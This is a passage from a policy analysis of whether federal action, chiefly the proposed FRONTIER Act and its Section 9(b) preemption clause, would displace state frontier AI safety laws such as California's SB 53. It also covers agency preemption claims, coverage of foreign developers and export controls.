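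The greatest danger to SB 53 is a less noticed provision of the order, which told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. SB 53 consists mostly of reporting and disclosure requirements. But the FCC, which regulates telephone networks and broadcasting, would need authority over AI developers, and the Communications Act doesn't mention them.

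An appeals court rejected a similar attempt in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019). The FCC had repealed its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites, and had also barred states from adopting their own. The court struck down that blanket ban because the FCC had disclaimed the authority it needed to impose one.

### The FTC's statement and the Colorado suits

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, carried out another part of the order on 1 July 2026, when it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC would treat an AI company as deceptive if it steered its system's outputs towards undisclosed objectives that users don't expect. In the FTC's view, Colorado's law pushes companies to do this and is "impliedly preempted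 to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

This is a conflict preemption argument with two weaknesses. First, a company could seemingly satisfy both laws by changing its outputs to comply with Colorado's and telling users that it had done so. Second, the FTC is offering an opinion, not making a rule, and Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that the document is framed as guidance. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argued in comments on the proposal that the FTC cannot preempt state laws that Congress has left alone.

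The Supreme Court has been sceptical of federal agencies' claims that their actions override state law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a Vermont musician who lost her arm after an injection sued the drug's maker over its warning label. The Food and Drug Administration had said in the preamble to a rule that its approval of labels overrode state-law suits like hers. The Court gave that statement no weight and upheld her damages award.

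The FTC's theory would have little effect on SB 53 even if courts accepted it, because SB 53 doesn't regulate what models output. A developer also doesn't hide an objective by publishing its test results and safeguards.

Colorado's AI Act dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, and both xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. According to EPIC, the new law drops "many important safety and testing requirements". The suits probably added pressure to replace the act, but Polis had asked for changes when he signed it in 2024, and legislators had already postponed it. The replacement also left the administration without a judgment to use against California.

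### The case for one rulebook

Technology companies have argued for years that AI needs one national law. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the group's chief economist counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. He estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

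It also concerns state AI laws as a whole, most of which have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The three frontier acts share so much text that the overlap between them adds little burden. A better argument for a single frontier law is that a fourth state could later demand tests that contradict Illinois's, and that the federal government has weapons scientists and intelligence agencies that a state office lacks.

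State legislators reply that Congress keeps proposing to remove their laws without putting anything comparable in place. In June 2026, 203 legislators from 42 states opposed a proposed freeze on state laws. In a letter quoted by Broadband Breakfast, they warned that the industry "will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". Public opinion also supports them, at least on the need for rules. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey in which 65 percent of Americans and 53 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

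### From a moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

Congress's first serious attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in the 2025 budget bill. It would have displaced state rules without creating federal ones. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, before California passed SB 53.

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the next proposal, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It offered federal duties for frontier developers in exchange for a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) finds that the draft's frontier sections borrowed heavily from the laws of California and New York and from Illinois's bill.

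States could still have enforced general laws and regulated models after deployment, so it was unclear how much of SB 53 the draft would have displaced. For example, a report published on release concerns deployment, but tests before release concern development. Trahan's office confirmed that the draft would override California's law on training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

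Critics of the draft included Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, while two software trade groups supported it. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) describes opposition in Trahan's own state. She and Obernolte then wrote a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). They introduced it on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan's office says Public Knowledge now supports the bill.

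Others have written rival bills. A bill from Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would preempt state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, according to her office's summary. Anthropic has given members of Congress its own draft. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic supported the three state acts, so its draft fits the earlier suggestion that regulated companies want the national rule to be a version they can accept.

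### What Section 9(b) would remove

Section 9(b), the preemption clause in the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), forbids states to adopt or enforce any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in the three areas at the core of the state acts: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting.

The word "new" is ambiguous. It could mean obligations created after the bill becomes law, in which case SB 53 would survive, or obligations beyond those in the federal act. The bill bans enforcing state laws as well as adopting them, which favours the second reading, since the ban on enforcement would otherwise add little. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. But courts start with the text, and California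 would have a reasonable argument that its act isn't new.

The table shows the likely result if courts adopt the sponsors' reading.

| State rule | Likely result under H.R. 9925 as introduced |
|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Removed |
| Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks | Removed |
| Illinois's annual audit | Removed |
| New York's and Illinois's disclosure statements | Probably removed, as a form of registration |
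| Whistleblower protection | Probably survives, because Section 9 doesn't mention it |
| Consumer protection and nuisance suits, such as California's against OpenAI | Survive as generally applicable law |
| State purchasing rules | Survive |
| Duties on companies that only host or use a model | Survive if they place no duties on its developer |

Section 9 may also cover models that the federal duties don't. The duties apply only above 10^26 operations, but Section 9 refers to disclosures about "an AI model" of any size. If California lowered its threshold to 5 × 10^24 operations to reach DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek could argue that Section 9 blocked the new rule, even though the federal act would impose no duties on the company.

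California could reply that the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, so a state framework rule for smaller models falls outside the clause. That reply is weaker for incident reports, because the clause covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without using the defined term. The Under Secretary of Commerce, who would run the scheme, could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. ARI similarly warns that loose drafting might extend the clause to laws protecting patients and consumers.

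The bill's timing is another weakness, because its ban on state rules would start on enactment, while large developers would have a year to publish a federal framework and Commerce would have 180 days to set up incident reporting. If Trump had signed the bill on 1 December 2026, California could not have enforced its framework rule after that day, and the federal one would not have begun until December 2027. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, praised the bill but asked Congress to leave state laws in place until their replacements are ready. The bill's ban also has no end date, whereas the ban in the June draft would have expired after three years.

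In return, Congress would impose stronger duties than any state does. Large developers would need an annual compliance audit, much like Illinois's. Very large developers would also need a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their safeguards are good enough, which no state requires an audit to do. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer that went a year without a framework could be fined up to $365 million.

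States would lose their own rules but could help enforce the federal ones. A state attorney general who opted in would receive incident reports and could sue for the same daily penalties or for an injunction. Trahan's office called this approach "cooperative federalism" when describing the June draft. California's attorney general might have more power over a foreign developer than SB 53 gives.

### A floor and a new Congress

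On 19 November 2026 Trahan published an outline, without the full text, of a new version of the federal act that would set a minimum standard for state laws instead of a maximum. Broadband Breakfast reports that state laws more protective than the federal act would remain in force, while weaker ones would be displaced. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) add in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

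Someone would have to decide which laws are more protective, and whether to compare whole acts or single provisions. California's usual 15-day reporting deadline is weaker than the 72-hour deadline in H.R. 9925, so a provision-by-provision test would displace it. The definitions of a large developer are harder to rank. The states require annual revenue above $500 million, while H.R. 9925 requires revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending, both over three years. A start-up with high AI spending and low revenue could qualify only under the federal act, while a high-revenue company with a modest AI budget could qualify only under the state laws.

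November's elections gave Democrats majorities in the new Congress, which Lau and colleagues put at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. H.R. 9925 will lapse when the old Congress ends in January, so its sponsors must start again. Even if every Democrat supported a federal floor, which would let states keep stricter laws, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto by Trump, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican House members. Trump has instead asked for a light national standard that displaces stricter state laws.

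A federal ceiling now looks unlikely without large concessions to Democrats. A floor could pass the House but might not pass the Senate. Congress could quite plausibly go another year or two without enacting a statute, and more states could copy the existing acts in the meantime. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in the same elections.

### SB 53's own deference clause

SB 53 lets developers meet California's incident-reporting requirements by following a federal standard that the state's Office of Emergency Services has designated. The office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter and it is meant to address catastrophic risk. The document need not require reports to California. A developer must first tell the office that it will follow the federal standard, and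 if it then breaks that standard, it also violates SB 53.

The clause doesn't cover frameworks or transparency reports, so a developer would still have to produce those. The clause would matter most under a federal floor or a voluntary federal scheme, because a federal ceiling would displace the state's reporting rule anyway.

H.R. 9925 would probably qualify. Its deadline is shorter, and it treats any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, while SB 53 counts only loss of control that causes death or injury. The federal wording would very likely have covered OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which California said fell outside its own rule. But if California designated such a law, its own office might stop receiving reports unless the attorney general opted in.

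### Whether H.R. 9925 covers foreign developers

The bill does not exempt foreign companies. It defines a frontier developer as any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained or begun to train a frontier model. Foreign commerce here means trade between the United States and other countries, so a Hangzhou laboratory that sold model access to Texans would qualify if it passed the compute threshold. Posting weights on an American website probably counts too, since the bill defines deployment to include making a model available for copying.

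A laboratory that sold only in China should fall outside it. In *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023), an American maker of radio remote controls had won about $96 million from European companies that used its trademarks, mostly on sales abroad. The Supreme Court sent the case back because the trademark law covered only infringing use in domestic commerce, even though it defined commerce very broadly. A court would probably look for a similar link to the United States here.

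The spending test counts only costs that a company pays or incurs "in interstate or foreign commerce". Zhipu reported spending about 2.2 billion yuan (roughly $300 million) on research and development in 2024, seven times its revenue. It could therefore reach $1 billion in spending over three years long before it had $500 million in annual sales. But salaries and electricity in Beijing may not count as American foreign commerce. If they don't, the test would leave out Chinese laboratories that spend as much as covered American ones.

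The bill would make it easier to penalise a foreign developer that does qualify. In the earlier example, Firm A had few American assets and a 0.75 percent chance of paying any penalty. At the maximum of $365 million for a year without a framework, its expected federal penalty would be about $2.7 million, just below the $3 million cost of complying. Federal courts' wider jurisdiction could also raise the chance of a valid judgment. If that chance rose from 50 to 80 percent, the expected penalty would be about $4.4 million, more than the cost of complying. Judges might impose far less than the maximum.

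H.R. 9925 would also allow frontier models to be kept off the market, which the state acts do not. A large developer could not deploy a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement. The penalty for doing so would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's, and a court could issue an injunction to enforce the ban. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

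A suspension would cover fine-tuned copies unless the order excluded them. It would bind anyone who knew of it and acted "in concert or participation" with the developer, perhaps including an American cloud company with a hosting contract. Someone in Oakland who had downloaded the weights months earlier could argue that he was acting alone.

The next table compares the three outcomes for each group of developers. It assumes that the developer has crossed the relevant thresholds.

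| Developers | Ceiling (H.R. 9925 as introduced) | Floor (Trahan's outline) | No federal statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Federal duties replace the state acts; older state laws still apply | Federal duties plus stricter state ones | State acts, backed by offices and assets in California |
| Elsewhere in the US | Same duties, enforceable nationwide | Same duties, with more than one enforcer | State acts; judgments usually enforceable across state lines, fines less surely |
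| Allied countries | Federal duties if they deal with the US; one rulebook | Federal duties plus those of states where they sell | Mainly the pressure of each state's market |
| China | Stronger penalties and exclusion on paper; states may be unable to reach smaller models | Same federal tools, and states could try lower thresholds | Little pressure on developers that only release weights |

The outcomes differ least for the Chinese models described earlier, because their published compute is below the threshold in both the state acts and H.R. 9925.

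### Import, transaction and export controls

The federal government can already restrict foreign technology without a frontier AI act. Import controls are the least useful of its powers, because foreign models are downloaded. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a company in Pakistan sent digital models of patients' teeth to Texas, where an affiliate used them to make dental aligners. A federal appeals court held that the commission could not block the files because its power covered only imported "articles", which the court read as physical things.

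Transaction controls suit software better. The Commerce Department can prohibit Americans from dealing in information technology from companies controlled by a foreign adversary such as China. In 2024 it used this power to ban US sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. A similar order could stop Amazon or Fireworks from hosting a Chinese model, and the department would not have to prove how much compute was used to train it.

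Freely available model weights would be harder to ban. The emergency powers statute behind these controls exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 a federal judge relied on that exemption to block Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. No court has decided whether model weights qualify. H.R. 9925 could add another obstacle, because its emergency orders would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That limit would not apply to a ban based on espionage.

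Export controls limit developers' access to what they need, mainly advanced chips, and the government has been loosening and tightening them at the same time. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. On 16 November the department moved to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries. A week later it put seven Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms can sell them.

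By limiting the supply of chips, these controls help keep Chinese laboratories below 10^26 operations, the threshold at which they would have to submit any documents to California. Looser controls could push them over it. Alibaba's share of the approved chips was 75,000. If all of them were Nvidia H200s, each sustaining about 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training, Alibaba could reach the threshold in about 39 days.

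None of these tools requires a laboratory to write a safety framework. The federal government could offer a licence or market access in return for one. States can't offer export licences in this way. But the conditions would have to address safety, and federal controls on Chinese technology have mostly addressed espionage and military power.

### Whether a threat is enough

A developer might stop taking SB 53 seriously if it expected Congress to abolish it. Section 9(b) would strengthen that incentive, because it would bar states from enforcing the old duties and might end lawsuits over past violations. In the earlier example, Firm B faced an expected penalty of $3.2 million in New York and a compliance cost of $3 million. A 10 percent chance that Congress would act before the state won would cut the expected penalty to about $2.9 million, making it slightly cheaper to ignore the law than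 to comply.

The public record does not show companies scaling back their compliance with state frontier AI laws in response to federal preemption efforts. Anthropic published its SB 53 framework eight days after Trump signed the executive order, and OpenAI published its own document two months after the White House asked Congress for preemption. One reason may be that the main federal proposals also require a framework, so companies would gain little by dropping theirs. The evidence is limited because both companies are in California, and because reports to the state are confidential, which would make it hard to detect a company that quietly did less.

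Threats have had more visible effects on legislatures. Utah's frontier bill died after a White House letter, and Colorado weakened its act while facing lawsuits. But Hochul signed the final RAISE amendments a week after the White House released its March framework, and Pritzker signed SB 315 a month after the June draft appeared. Of the states that gave way, Utah had Republican leaders and Colorado had a governor who already disliked the law.

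Older disputes suggest that companies change their positions depending on who seems likely to win. In 2019 the first Trump administration revoked California's power to set greenhouse gas standards for cars. Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW kept a voluntary agreement with the state to cut emissions. General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler backed the administration in court, but General Motors switched sides within three weeks of Joe Biden's election in 2020.

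A lawsuit can also stop a state from enforcing its law before any judge rules. The Justice Department sued California over its net neutrality law in 2018, on the day the governor signed it. The law was due to take effect in January 2019, but the state agreed not to enforce it while related litigation continued. The department dropped its case in February 2021, and internet providers didn't have to comply until that March, a little over two years after the original date.
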